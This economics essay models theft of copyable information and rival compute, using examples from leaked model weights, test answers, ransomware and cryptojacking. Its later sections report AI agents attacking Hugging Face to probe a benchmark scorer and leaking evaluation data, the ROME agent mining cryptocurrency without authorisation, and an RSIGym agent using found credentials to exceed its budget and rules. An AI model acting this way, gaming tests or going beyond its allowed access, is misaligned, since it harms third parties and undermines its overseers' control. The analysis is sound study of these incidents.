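Countries have faced a similar choice between inventing and copying. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022), a think tank commentary, describes espionage as a cheaper but riskier route to innovation for countries that struggled to pay for research. It cites a 2020 study which found that industrial espionage narrowed the productivity gap between East and West Germany, though covert efforts brought fewer breakthroughs than direct research. This shows that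 copying can benefit the copier, but not whether West German firms did less research as a result, which is the effect that matters most in the model.

### Too much guarding or too little

Grossman extends the model by assuming that a few people are far more talented than the rest at inventing, but no better at piracy. If these talented people are rare enough and talented enough, all of them invent and everyone else chooses piracy.

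Suppose θ is still 0.5 and there are eight ordinary agents for every talented one. The talented agent could create ideas worth 810 working full time, and the others could create almost nothing, so average potential is still about 90. The ordinary agents all become pirates, so R = 8 and the rule G = √(θR) gives G = 2. The talented agent spends two thirds of its time guarding and creates ideas worth 270. It keeps a third of that, or 90, and the eight pirates get 22.5 each.

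If all the talented agents guarded much less, with G just above 0.5, each would create ideas worth almost 540, twice as much as before, but keep only a ninth of that, about 60. The eight pirates would get nearly 60 each. A talented agent would still get slightly more from inventing than from piracy, so the ideas would still be created. But each talented agent would be 30 worse off than with heavy guarding, so none chooses to guard so little. Each counts every unit it keeps from a pirate as a gain, although guarding only changes which agent gets that unit and uses time that could have gone into creating.

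Grossman concludes that inventors "probably" guard their ideas more than would maximise the saleable value of what they create, but he shows this only for the case with a few very talented inventors. When everyone is equally talented, his equations suggest that inventors guard too little. If all 300 agents in the earlier example committed to G just above 0.5, piracy would yield less than inventing and nobody would do it. Each agent would create ideas worth almost 60 and keep all of that value, instead of ending up with 40. But with no pirates, each inventor would do better to stop guarding, and piracy would then become worthwhile again.

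The gain from deterring a pirate therefore depends on what it would create instead. Output rises a lot if the agent could create ideas worth 90, but hardly at all if it could create almost nothing, and deterring that second kind of agent also takes a great deal of guarding. If talented agents are a hundred times as productive as ordinary ones, the talented agents would have to guard for more than 50 hours per hour of creating to be sure that the ordinary ones gave up piracy.

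The extension also implies that concentrating talent in a few agents can raise total output, because the pirates then waste little talent. Whether it does depends on θ. In the example with θ = 0.5, the nine agents produce 30 per head, less than the 40 that equally talented agents would produce. If piracy is much easier, with θ = 2, the same nine agents produce about 18 per head, while equally talented ones would produce only 10.

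The law can reduce the need for private guarding by lowering θ, but the best amount of legal protection depends on the size of the market. Boldrin and Levine (2005), in *Intellectual Property and Market Size*, find that the socially optimal amount generally falls as the market grows. This is plausible because an inventor whose idea costs 10 to develop must keep 10% of a market worth 100 to recover the cost, but only 1% of a market worth 1,000. In *The Economics of Ideas and Intellectual Property*, Boldrin and Levine (2005) go further and challenge the case for government-granted monopolies over ideas. That dispute depends partly on whether the economic unit is the idea or the copy that embodies it.

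### Data that nobody else gets to use

Every idea in the pirate model gets sold, by the inventor or by pirates. But a holder with good security can keep a copyable thing to itself. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2019; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020), Jones and Tonetti study why a firm might withhold data that it could sell and still use.

In their model, each firm makes its product from labour and data, and every unit it sells generates one unit of data. A firm is also more productive when it can use other firms' data. In one of their examples, software that diagnoses skin cancer would improve if its makers could train it on images from every hospital instead of one network. But the more data a firm sells, the more likely it is that a competitor will take over its product. In their numerical example, a firm that sold all of its data would be expected to last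 only five years.

A firm therefore sells data only up to the point where the extra revenue just covers the extra risk of being displaced, which is less than would be best for society. *Consumers should own their data* (Jones and Tonetti) explains that when a firm is displaced, the knowledge of how to make its product remains, and a new firm makes it instead. The old firm's shareholders lose their investment, but for the economy only the ownership changes.

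In the numerical example in Jones and Tonetti's working paper, firms that own the data sell 13% of it to others, while the amount that maximizes welfare is 56%. That amount is below 100% because the model also counts the loss of privacy. The shortfall is as bad for consumers as a cut of about 7% in what they consume. If consumers own the data instead, they sell 49%, and welfare is more than 99% of the best possible. Consumers have no business to lose to a competitor, so this result supports the explanation that firms sell too little because they fear displacement. A ban on selling data reduces welfare to 40% of the best possible.

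Jones and Tonetti offer these figures as an illustration, not as estimates for a real economy. They assume that every firm's data is equally useful, which they think suits a single industry such as radiology better than a whole country. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous* objects that the conclusions depend on how Jones and Tonetti define data and rivalry. Their model includes a weight for how much a firm gains from other firms' data. If that weight is zero, hoarding data does no harm because sharing it would bring no benefit. For instance, a list of one firm's customers may be of little use to a firm in another trade.

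Most of the useful data sharing in this model fails to happen, yet none of the waste is spending on conflict, since firms neither break in to take data nor pay to protect it. Data are easier to withhold than ideas because, as Jones and Tonetti point out, a firm can encrypt data and control them tightly, while ideas tend to spread as engineers change jobs.

Their model leaves out the decision to collect data, because it treats data as a by-product of sales. Secrecy therefore can't be justified in the model as a reward for collecting data. In slides on the same model, Jones and Tonetti (2020) list a weaker incentive to collect or create data among the possible drawbacks of forced sharing. Data that are expensive to produce, such as commissioned expert answers, are closer to the ideas in the pirate model. Opening such data to everyone would improve the use of existing data but might reduce how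 much is produced later.

### Inventors and pirates that are software

Neither model was built for AI agents, so we can only infer what each implies for them. The assumption that everyone can switch freely between inventing and piracy seems to suit software better than people, since an agent could write code one hour and probe a server the next without giving up a career. If agents pursue income, the two activities should come to pay about the same fairly quickly. But most agents carry out tasks that someone else sets. In that case the owner chooses between inventing and piracy, and may have to answer for the theft in court. An owner with many agents also has no reason to make them pirate each other's work.

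Agents that run on copies of one model are about equally talented, so the version in which everyone has the same ability suits them. In that version, piracy would stop altogether if everyone guarded their ideas slightly more. People would struggle to keep this up, because each inventor would be tempted to guard less once the pirates had gone. An operator could build the same defences into every copy and prevent individual agents from switching them off.

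A mix of a few strong models and many weak ones looks more like the version with a few talented inventors, but it may not meet one of Grossman's conditions. Talented agents can be better pirates than the others, but talent must matter more for creating ideas than for stealing them. A model that is good at writing software is probably also good at finding flaws in it. If strong models are as far ahead of weak ones at stealing as they are at creating, we can no longer expect the strong models to invent and the weak ones to pirate.

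The share of agents that turn pirate in the pirate model does not depend on how many agents there are. At θ = 0.5 it is a third, whether there are 300 agents or 3 million. In *Inventing or spying* (Cozzi, 2001), however, researchers can pick up hints of each other's unfinished inventions before a patent protects them, and a larger skilled population has a stronger incentive to spy relative to inventing. This difference between the models could be important because operators can duplicate agents cheaply, but only where the reward goes to whoever finishes first.

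Agents also have a reason to create things for their own use. Say two agents each need a software tool that is worth $100 to either of them and costs $30 to write. An agent that writes the tool is $70 ahead even if the other copies it at once, so neither would go without the tool to stop the other from having it. Each would still prefer to wait and copy, which would leave it $100 ahead. They would probably waste time while both wait, or duplicate work if both give up waiting at the same time. The tool still gets written, unlike an idea whose only value to its inventor is the income from selling it.

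## Data, code and model weights: what the holder loses

We can estimate d for a particular file by asking what its holder can no longer do once another agent has a copy. Usually the holder loses only what depended on others not having the file, such as customers who can now buy the same thing elsewhere.

Split the file's value V into U, the value of using it, which copying leaves intact, and E, the value of being the only one who has it. If a copy destroys a fraction s of E, then

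d = sE/(U + E).

Suppose a data set is worth 60 to its owner for training its own models and 40 in licence fees. A thief that takes away half of the licensing business causes a loss of 20 out of 100, so d = 0.2. A thief that uses the data in a market the owner doesn't serve may cause almost no loss. So d depends on both the file and who takes it.

The estimates below are rough judgements based on this reasoning, not measurements.

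| Information | What the holder can still do | What it may lose | d, least harmful taker | d, most harmful taker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Train models on it | Licence fees, a lead over competitors | About 0 | 0.4 |
| Source code | Run it and change it | A lead, secrecy about weak points | About 0 | 0.3 |
| Model weights | Run the model and sell access | Part of the profit margin | About 0 | 0.7 |
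| Test answers | Test anyone who hasn't seen them | Meaningful scores from those who have | About 0 | 1 or more |
| An unrepaired software flaw | Exploit it until someone repairs it | Time before the repair | About 0 | 1 |

The holder loses relatively little when a competitor could have collected the same training data for itself. If anyone could assemble the same web pages for 10, exclusive possession of them can't be worth much more than 10. Commissioned expert answers are harder to replace. A leak of personal records can also hurt the people they describe. Because those people are neither holder nor taker, d reflects their loss only where the holder has to compensate them.

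A company whose source code is stolen can still run and improve its software, while the thief has a snapshot that slowly goes out of date. The worse danger is often that someone reads the code to find its weak points. The code may then keep its full value to its owner, while something it protects loses value.

### Knowledge that pays only its first holder

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) distinguishes what information is worth to one person from what it is worth to everyone together. Suppose an agent learns a day early that the price of rented chips will rise from $2 to $4 an hour. It reserves 1,000 hours at $2, resells them at $4 and makes $2,000. The seller misses out on the same $2,000, and the number of chip-hours stays the same. If everyone hears the news at once, the price jumps to $4 before anybody can profit by buying.

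In Hirshleifer's simplest case, people only trade goods that already exist, and he concludes that a whole community should pay nothing to learn the future together. *Social value of homo economicus* (2009), a blog post that quotes this passage, objects that the result assumes perfectly economic people and contradicts common sense. The fixed supply of goods seems to matter more than that assumption. If a day's notice lets someone bring idle chips into service, the news has social value. Hirshleifer also distinguishes foreknowledge of what time would reveal anyway from the discovery of something that would otherwise stay hidden.

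Sharing pure foreknowledge with everyone makes d equal to 1 and leaves nobody with a trading profit. Each agent would still spend up to $2,000 to learn it first, although neither that spending nor a successful copy of the file adds any value.

Test answers are similar if a test-taker gets them. The examiner can still read its answer key, but it learns little from the score of anyone else who has read it. If the examiner knows about the leak, it can replace the test. When the old test was worth 100 and an equally good new one costs 30, replacing it limits the loss to about 30. An examiner that keeps trusting inflated scores might approve an unsafe product and lose more than the test was worth, so d can be greater than 1.

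Knowing about a software flaw is useful to an attacker only until someone repairs it. Suppose an attacker gains v for each day the flaw stays open, and the chance of repair is h per day. The flaw lasts 1/h days on average, so knowing about it is worth v/h. Then a second, equally active attacker learns of it. If only the attackers' activity leads to the flaw being discovered, the daily chance of repair doubles to 2h and the flaw lasts half as long. The first attacker loses half the original value (d = 1/2) and the second gains half (t = 1/2). If half the original chance of repair came from routine checks, the daily chance rises to 1.5h. Each attacker then gets two thirds of the original value, so d = 1/3 and t = 2/3.

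The first attacker loses more if the software's maker learns of the flaw, because the maker repairs it and the attacker's knowledge becomes worthless. The maker and its users may gain far more than the attacker loses, which makes this one of the few cases where d = 1 and the transfer is still plainly good for the group. Stolen passwords are similar, except that the rightful holder can make the thief's copy useless by choosing a new password.

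### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a software flaw and bring back a string, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board they had improvised. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

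The first explanation was that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions. Hugging Face concluded this in its technical timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) also describes the group as focused on getting its answers.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research came to a different view after six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to understand how the scorer worked. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check whether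 they had used the intended flaw. They hoped records of other runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show them how to get past that check.

The second account has better evidence. Hugging Face inferred the motive from logs of what the agents did, while Wijk and colleagues had the written reasoning of about 1,300 agents. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so their exact proportions are less certain than the main finding. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that most agents already had the right flag, though it also names looking up solutions online as a primary cause. In a shorter post with the same title as the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that motives varied, with some agents joining to find solutions to specific tasks or to obtain shared infrastructure and credentials.

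Either way, the agents were after information that turned out to be worth nothing to them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have submitted the flags they had. According to OpenAI, the effort didn't improve their scores. In the contest formulas, then, t has to be what the taker believes it will gain, because a false belief about a prize can start a fight as easily as a true one.

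The agents had little reason to fight over what they found, because a trick that worked on the scorer for one agent would work for all of them. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own task so that the others could learn from the result. Wijk and colleagues found that these agents were generally inclined to help their peers. The agents did get in each other's way when using things they couldn't copy. OpenAI quotes one agent complaining that another group's traffic was blocking its queue and that the group had ignored requests to pause.

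The agents also found information that they thought was harmful to have. An agent that had seen the reverse-engineered flag called itself "poisoned", because it expected the scorer to search its record for the flag's first appearance and disqualify it. Agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flag. An agent can leave spare chips unused, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume, but it can't undo having seen a file, so the file's value may be negative if someone else can check what the agent has seen.

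### What Hugging Face kept and what the attack cost

Hugging Face still had its files after the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders accessed a limited set of internal data sets and obtained several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and data sets. According to the later timeline that Schneier quotes, the agents accessed the contents of only five customer data sets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related benchmark. They also read some operational records about search queries.

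OpenAI says that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under test, copied some private evaluation data into a public data set. This may have done more lasting harm than the other acts, because any test answers in that data would be less useful afterward. Whoever wrote the test would bear that loss.

Most of Hugging Face's known losses came from responding to the break-in. The company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and hired outside forensic specialists. It had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions to learn what the agents had touched. It has not put a price on this work. TechSpot reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for a major commitment of computing power to build defences, but this request is not an estimate of the damage.

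Forlini (2026) reports in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that OpenAI had spent 3 million GPU-hours on its investigation by early August, equivalent to about 340 chips running for a year. Three infrastructure experts told Forlini that this computing time was worth between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the type of chip. OpenAI may have taken the hours from its research budget rather than buying more, in which case it lost the research those chips would have done. It also delayed some large training runs. Most of the computing time used up by the hunt for copyable information was used after the hunt ended, and those hours could not be used for anything else.

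The holder's loss therefore needs another term. Let K be the cost of a successful break-in apart from the effect of the copy itself: finding out what happened, rebuilding machines and checking that nobody has altered the originals. The holder then loses dV + K, as if its loss fraction were d + K/V. For a file worth 100 with d = 0.05 and K = 40, the effective loss fraction is 0.45. With t = 1, the holder's best spending on defence rises from about 0.2 to 9.6. Companies may guard dull internal files with some care because a break-in would undermine their confidence in everything else on the same machines.

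### Model weights and copies made from outputs

A laboratory whose weights leak can still run the model and sell access to it, but its profit margin is at risk. Forlini cites a December 2025 report by The Information that OpenAI charged customers a 70% margin over its computing costs, up from 52% a year earlier. Suppose this means that the computing for $100 of sales costs $30. If a competitor with stolen weights forces the laboratory to halve its price and usage stays the same, the laboratory's margin falls from $70 to $20, a loss of 71%. This is a pessimistic case, because some customers stay with a supplier they trust and the competitor needs a lot of hardware before it can serve many of them.

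A competitor can also copy part of a model's ability without access to the weights. In *distillation*, it sends the model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. The copy is usually imperfect, so the competitor gains less than it would from the weights, and the holder collects fees for the questions. If the holder loses 15 out of 100 in business because of the copy, and the competitor paid 1 for its queries, then d = 0.14.

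Distillation is hard to prevent because the copier needs the model's replies, which the laboratory is selling. The laboratory can close suspicious accounts or limit how many questions each may ask, but it has to show paying customers the replies. It can still withhold the model's intermediate reasoning, which would be especially useful for training. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI let the outside investigators Wijk and colleagues publish only thirty verbatim snippets of its agents' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase others.

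In response to the same incident, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was further restricting access to model weights and had quarantined those of the internal model that led the attack. That model was never meant for public release, so OpenAI might have lost few sales from a leak. The people whose systems a copy could attack would have had more to lose, but d does not include their losses or those of the people described in a leaked data set.

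### How long a lead lasts

Exclusive weights lose value even if nobody steals them, because other developers catch up. Some publish their weights for anyone to download, and the gap between these open models and the best closed ones gives a rough idea of how long secrecy preserves an advantage. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of capabilities was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had earlier estimated the lag at three months and 7 points.

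Suppose a model has a one-year life and earns its owner 10 a month until an open model matches it, then 2 a month. If an open model catches up after four months, the model is worth 4 × 10 + 8 × 2 = 56. If a thief puts the weights on the market on the first day, and this has the same effect as an open rival, the owner earns only 12 × 2 = 24. It loses 32, so d = 0.57. If the theft comes after three months, the owner gets 18 from the remaining nine months instead of 26, so d = 0.31. After four months, the owner has no exclusivity left to lose. Under these assumptions, a laboratory should guard its newest weights much more heavily than last year's.

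The four-month figure doesn't show how large these numbers are in practice. It measures how long an open model takes to reach the same score, but doesn't measure how much customers pay for the lead or whether they switch. It is also an average over many kinds of task. *Epoch AI's Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although poor service from the companies that host open models may exaggerate the gap on private tests.

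A lag in months also doesn't show how far ahead the leader is now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, an open model that scored 51 on another index in June 2026. It had matched GPT-5.4, a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60. A thief that took the leader's weights would have a model that scored nine points higher than GLM-5.2.

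The lag also does not show how open developers catch up. They may use distillation, published research or their own experiments, and only distillation is a form of copying that the leader could try to stop. The lag is measured from release, although a laboratory may already have used the model internally for months. But if a second closed laboratory catches up before any open one does, the exclusive period is shorter than four months.

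Open weights can be useful to agents on either side of a fight. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the material. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead, which didn't deprive anyone else of their copy.

### Locking the original

An intruder that copies a file and then deletes the original makes the file much like a rival prize. *Ransomware* does this reversibly by encrypting the victim's files, and the attacker demands payment for the key. Some attackers also copy the files first and threaten to publish them, so they can still demand payment if the victim doesn't need the key.

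Let d₀ be the loss from copying alone, b the chance that the holder can restore the file from a backup, and r the cost of restoring it, as a fraction of V. If an intruder copies the file and locks the original for good, the holder's loss fraction is

d = (1 − b) + b(d₀ + r).

With no backup, b = 0 and d = 1, however harmless the copy was. If d₀ = 0.2 and r = 0.05, a backup that works nine times in ten lowers d to 0.325, and a perfect one lowers it to 0.25. Backups can't reduce d below d₀, because the intruder still has its copy.

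Backups weaken the attacker's demand for payment. Without a backup, the holder in this example would pay up to 0.8V for the key, the difference between losing everything and losing 0.2V. With a backup that works nine times in ten, the key is worth at most 0.125V. Backups don't affect the threat to publish, but paying for silence is a poor purchase because the victim can't check that the attacker has destroyed its copy.

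Deleting the original helps some takers far more than others. For a secret that is valuable only while exclusive, with d = 1 and t = 0.3, a taker that copies the file expects to make about 0.016V from the contest. If it can also delete the original, it becomes the only holder, t rises to 1, and its expected profit rises to 0.25V, the same as in a fight over a chip-hour. If the holder has good backups, the taker can't become the only holder, so such secrets are less attractive to steal.

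If copying a file barely harms the holder, a taker that only wants to use the file has no such reason to delete the original, and its expected profit is lower if the holder expects deletion. When d = 0.2 and t = 1, the holder puts up little defense and the taker's expected profit is 0.69V. If the holder has no backup and expects the taker to delete the original, it defends the file as if d were 1, and the taker's expected profit drops to 0.25V.

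Ransom doesn't necessarily make up for this. Suppose the holder would pay 0.4V to get the file back. If an attack succeeds, the taker now gains 1.4V and the holder loses 0.6V. The holder raises its defence from 0.028V to 0.126V, the taker's effort roughly doubles to 0.294V, and the attack succeeds 70% of the time instead of 83%. The taker expects to make 0.69V, almost exactly what it would make without demanding a ransom. This assumes that the holder anticipates the ransom demand. Ransom is much more profitable against a holder that has prepared only for copying.

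More backups also give a thief more places to steal the file from. Suppose each stored copy has a 10% chance of being lost and a 2% chance of leaking, and that these events are independent. Keeping three copies instead of one cuts the chance of losing the file from 10% to 0.1% but raises the chance of a leak from 2% to 5.9%. If a leak is as bad as losing the file, as with an exclusive secret, two copies give the smallest expected loss. If a leak is only a fifth as bad, three copies are better.

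That calculation assumes the copies are independent, and they may not be. An intruder with an administrator's password may be able to reach every copy at once, and then three copies give no more protection against deletion than one. A single copy on a disk with no network connection may be worth more than several that share a login.

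## Computing time

Compute is a flow that arrives at a steady rate, and its owner has to use it at once or lose it. A chip that stands idle for an hour can't work twice as fast during the next hour to make up for it. The owner can store what the chips produce, such as a trained model, and can restore a deleted file from a backup, but can't store or recover unused computing time.

Cloud companies sell compute by the hour. TechRadar's *Rent a supernode by the hour* reported in August 2026 that Alibaba Cloud had begun renting out a large AI system this way. Customers of other providers can often reserve hours in advance, but a reserved hour is wasted if the customer has nothing to run then.

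### Chips multiplied by hours

An intruder usually takes computing time rather than the chips themselves. It runs its programs on the owner's machines until somebody notices and removes them. The amount taken is the number of chips used multiplied by the hours until removal, so an intruder that uses 200 chips for 48 hours takes 9,600 chip-hours.

Fast detection is especially useful for protecting compute, because evicting an intruder ends its use of the chips. An owner who finds and evicts the intruder after 12 hours instead of 48 saves three quarters of the chip-hours it would have used. But detection after 12 hours doesn't recover a file that the intruder copied in the first ten minutes.

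An intruder that takes more chips may keep them for less time, because heavy use is easier to notice. If the chance of eviction in each hour is h, an intruder using q chips stays for 1/h hours on average and can expect to get q/h chip-hours. Doubling q doubles this total if h stays the same, leaves it unchanged if h also doubles, and reduces it if h more than doubles. Antiy's *Analysis of the Mining Trojan App Miner Activity* describes a malicious program, first seen in March 2024, that uses other people's processors to earn cryptocurrency. It adjusts its workload to the machine and stays below full use so that the owner won't notice.

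### How busy the machines are

Although a chip-hour is rival, the holder loses work only if it would have used the hour. Suppose a data centre has N chips and keeps a fraction u of them busy, which leaves (1 − u)N idle. If an intruder takes q chips and the owner's scheduler moves work onto whatever is free, the intruder displaces q − (1 − u)N chips' worth of work, or none if there are enough idle chips. Before power costs, the holder's loss as a fraction of the value taken is

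d = 1 − (1 − u)N/q,

or 0 if that is negative.

With 1,000 chips at 70% utilisation, 300 are idle, and an intruder can use 200 of them for 48 hours without displacing any work. At 95% utilisation only 50 are idle, so the same intruder displaces work from 150 chips. That is 7,200 of the 9,600 chip-hours it uses, so the displaced fraction, d, is 0.75.

| Utilisation of the 1,000 chips | Chip-hours displaced, out of 9,600 taken | d before power costs |
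|---|---|---|
| 70%, steady | 0 | 0 |
| 85%, steady | 2,400 | 0.25 |
| 95%, steady | 7,200 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 9,600 | 1 |
| 70% on average, but full for 60% of the time | 5,760 | 0.60 |

At low utilisation, a contest over compute is much like one over a file that does little harm when it spreads. The holder has little reason to resist, and somebody gets to use hours that would have been wasted. Stealth also limits the holder's loss. An intruder that uses 50 chips for ten days takes 12,000 chip-hours, more than the one in the table, but displaces no work if utilisation is a steady 95%.

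The last row of the table shows why average utilisation can mislead. The machines are full 60% of the time and a quarter full the rest, which averages 70%. The intruder does no harm in the quiet hours, but in the busy hours every chip it uses displaces work.

AI training can have this uneven pattern. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team linked to Alibaba, describes training a coding agent called ROME with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training process adjusts it according to how well the attempts score. Demand for chips peaks when a new batch of attempts starts. Most attempts finish quickly, but a few run for a long time and leave many chips underused. The team's system then assigns some of those chips to the next stage of training until the next batch starts.

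A well-run operator has less spare computing time than its workload suggests, because it already uses the quiet periods. An intruder may also do more damage than the number of displaced hours implies. In the type of training that *Let It Flow* describes, the chips that update the model wait until enough attempts are complete, so taking chips away from the attempts can leave the updating chips idle.

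The formula also assumes that the intruder leaves running jobs alone or lets the scheduler move them. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes mining malware that shuts down any program making heavy use of the processor, so that all of the processor is free for mining. If such an intruder picks 200 of the 1,000 chips at random when utilisation is 70%, about 140 of the 200 will be busy. Unless the owner restarts those jobs elsewhere, it loses 6,720 chip-hours over the two days, so d is 0.70 even though 300 chips were already idle. Alibaba Cloud warns customers that the load from mining programs can crash a system or interrupt its service, which may harm the owner more than losing the chip-hours.

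Displaced work isn't always lost, however. After the eviction at 95% utilisation, the owner again has 50 idle chips, which can make up the 7,200 displaced chip-hours in 144 hours, or six days. If the jobs can wait that long, the owner suffers only a delay. In that case d is closer to the loss from being six days late, which might be trivial for an archive search and serious for a laboratory racing a competitor to release a model. At 100% utilisation, the owner has no spare chips to catch up with.

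### What the hours are worth

*The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), a study of a cryptocurrency called Pearl, reports renting RTX 3090s, which are modest consumer graphics cards, for $0.17 to $0.28 an hour. At those rates, the intruder's 9,600 hours are worth $1,632 to $2,688, and the 7,200 displaced hours are worth $1,224 to $2,016.

Data-centre chips cost more. The estimates Forlini collected for OpenAI's investigation work out at $1.33 to $5 an hour. At those prices, the same two-day intrusion would use $12,800 to $48,000 of computing time and displace work worth $9,600 to $36,000.

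GPU rental rates can change quickly. In June, Uko (2026) reported in *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts* that rental costs had jumped 38%. If rents rise because chips are scarce, machines are probably busier too. Each hour an intruder takes is then worth more and displaces more work.

Uko's headline figures imply that each card draws 350 watts, so running 200 cards for 48 hours uses 3,360 kilowatt-hours. At an assumed price of $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, that costs $336, or between 13% and 21% of the rental value of those hours. The true extra cost is somewhat lower because idle cards also draw some power, although cooling would raise it again. So d could be around 0.15 even at 70% utilisation, where the intruder displaces no work.

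The taker's gain depends on what it does with the hours. If an agent would otherwise have rented the chips for its task, t is about 1. A miner may get much less. The Pearl researchers mined for about eight hours on several rented cards and received 1.2477 coins. At the market price of $0.76 each, the coins were worth about $0.95, while renting the cards cost about $5.70, so t was about one sixth. (The paper reports a net loss of $5.44, but its own prices give $4.75.)

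Someone renting the chips would lose money on mining like that, but a hijacker pays neither rent nor electricity, so the $0.95 is all income. Theft can therefore make it worthwhile to use chips in ways that no paying customer would. But the hijacker and the victim together can gain almost nothing. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for those eight hours would have cost roughly $0.70 to $1.20, about as much as the coins were worth. The currency is advertised as rewarding useful work, but according to the researchers, the standard mining software appears to contain no code for running AI models.

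This difference in t has a large effect in the contest formulas. Against the holder at 95% utilisation (d = 0.75), an agent that needs the chips (t = 1) puts in effort worth 0.245V and succeeds 57% of the time, while a miner (t = 1/6) puts in 0.025V and succeeds 18% of the time. The operator of a busy data centre should therefore worry more about an agent with a large job and nowhere to run it than about one that wants coins. Miners are a bigger nuisance on machines that their owners barely use or watch.

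### ROME's unauthorised mining

The developers of ROME, an AI agent, reported that some of the computing time for its training had gone into cryptocurrency mining. According to their paper, *Let It Flow*, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, including patterns consistent with mining. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals and in several runs. When the team compared the timing of the alerts with its own records, the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The team found in the logs that the agent itself had started the steps that led to the traffic.

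That is reasonably good evidence that the agent's actions caused the alerts. The team also states that GPU capacity assigned to the agent went to mining, which took compute away from training and raised costs. But the account doesn't give the number of chips or hours, the coins earned or the cost. Without the hours and the utilisation at the time, we can't work out d. The team describes chips being underused during training, so some of the mining may have displaced very little.

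It is also unclear which model did it. The paper attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning but describes it in the section on preparing training data, and the team used several models to produce such data. News reports assumed the agent was ROME.

The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) reported that the agent mined cryptocurrency because it had apparently decided that more computing resources and money would help it complete its tasks. Oramas's *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training* (2026) gave much the same explanation. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the case with the kind of universal drives that Omohundro described.

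The paper doesn't support this reading. It says the task prompts didn't ask for the behaviour and the tasks didn't require it. It explains the mining and other violations as "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL optimization". The word "instrumental" may have encouraged the press version, since theorists use it for goals that serve a further goal. But an agent doesn't normally pursue a side effect for a purpose, and the paper doesn't identify any purpose the coins would have served.

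Another problem with the press version is that mining used compute to make money. It didn't get the agent any more chips, because those were already assigned to the training run. The money could still help an agent that planned to spend it, but no such plan or spending appears in the account. Other explanations are possible. For example, the agent may have started a miner because it misread a security exercise. It would help to know whether the episodes with mining scored better than those without, because if they didn't, there is no obvious reason why training would have encouraged mining.

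ROME is therefore evidence that an agent can divert compute without being asked to, but it provides little evidence about whether agents do this because they want more resources. Unlike the intruder in an ordinary break-in, the agent already had legitimate access to the machines. Access controls that keep outsiders off the chips don't stop an agent from using its own allotment for the wrong job.

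### Hijacked machines and borrowed credentials

People have been stealing computing time for much longer, usually to mine cryptocurrency, which is called *cryptojacking*. The security companies' reports describe how particular programs behave, which isn't enough to estimate how much computing time thieves take worldwide. They do show that thieves fight one another for machines, as one would expect with a rival prize. For example, the malware that Unit 42 describes removes several competing miners before it installs itself.

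If one miner has already stolen all of a machine's capacity, a second miner that evicts it takes nothing more from the owner. The two miners can spend a lot of effort on a contest whose outcome may not matter to the owner.

Utilisation matters less to a victim that rents its machines. Trend Micro's *Groups Target Alibaba ECS Instances for Cryptojacking*, from 2021, points out that customers who let their cloud service add machines automatically as demand rises can face unexpected charges. The service adds machines to handle the miner's load, so the customer's own programs may run as well as before. If the miner causes 9,600 hours of extra rental at $0.28 an hour, the customer loses $2,688 and d = 1, although no work was displaced. The cloud company may gain if the customer pays the bill and the machines would otherwise have been idle.

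A stolen key to a commercial AI model works in a similar way. The thief sends questions to the model, the provider's chips answer them and the key's owner gets the bill. At the 70% margin that Forlini cited for OpenAI, $100 of charges costs the provider $30 in computing. If the owner pays, it loses $100 and the provider makes $70. If the provider cancels the bill, it loses the $30, plus whatever it could have earned from customers it had no room to serve.

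An AI agent has already used computing time outside its budget, on a tiny scale. *RSIGym*, a test environment in which AI agents do research on improving AI systems, gives them a limited budget for services such as training runs. The agent's own model runs on a separate account. *RSIGym* (2026) reports that in one run, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found the credentials for that account and used them to send requests to about 14 models. It checked its balance before and after each request and saw that the requests cost it nothing. The experiment's rules allowed it to use only one model as a teacher, so it got around that restriction as well as its budget.

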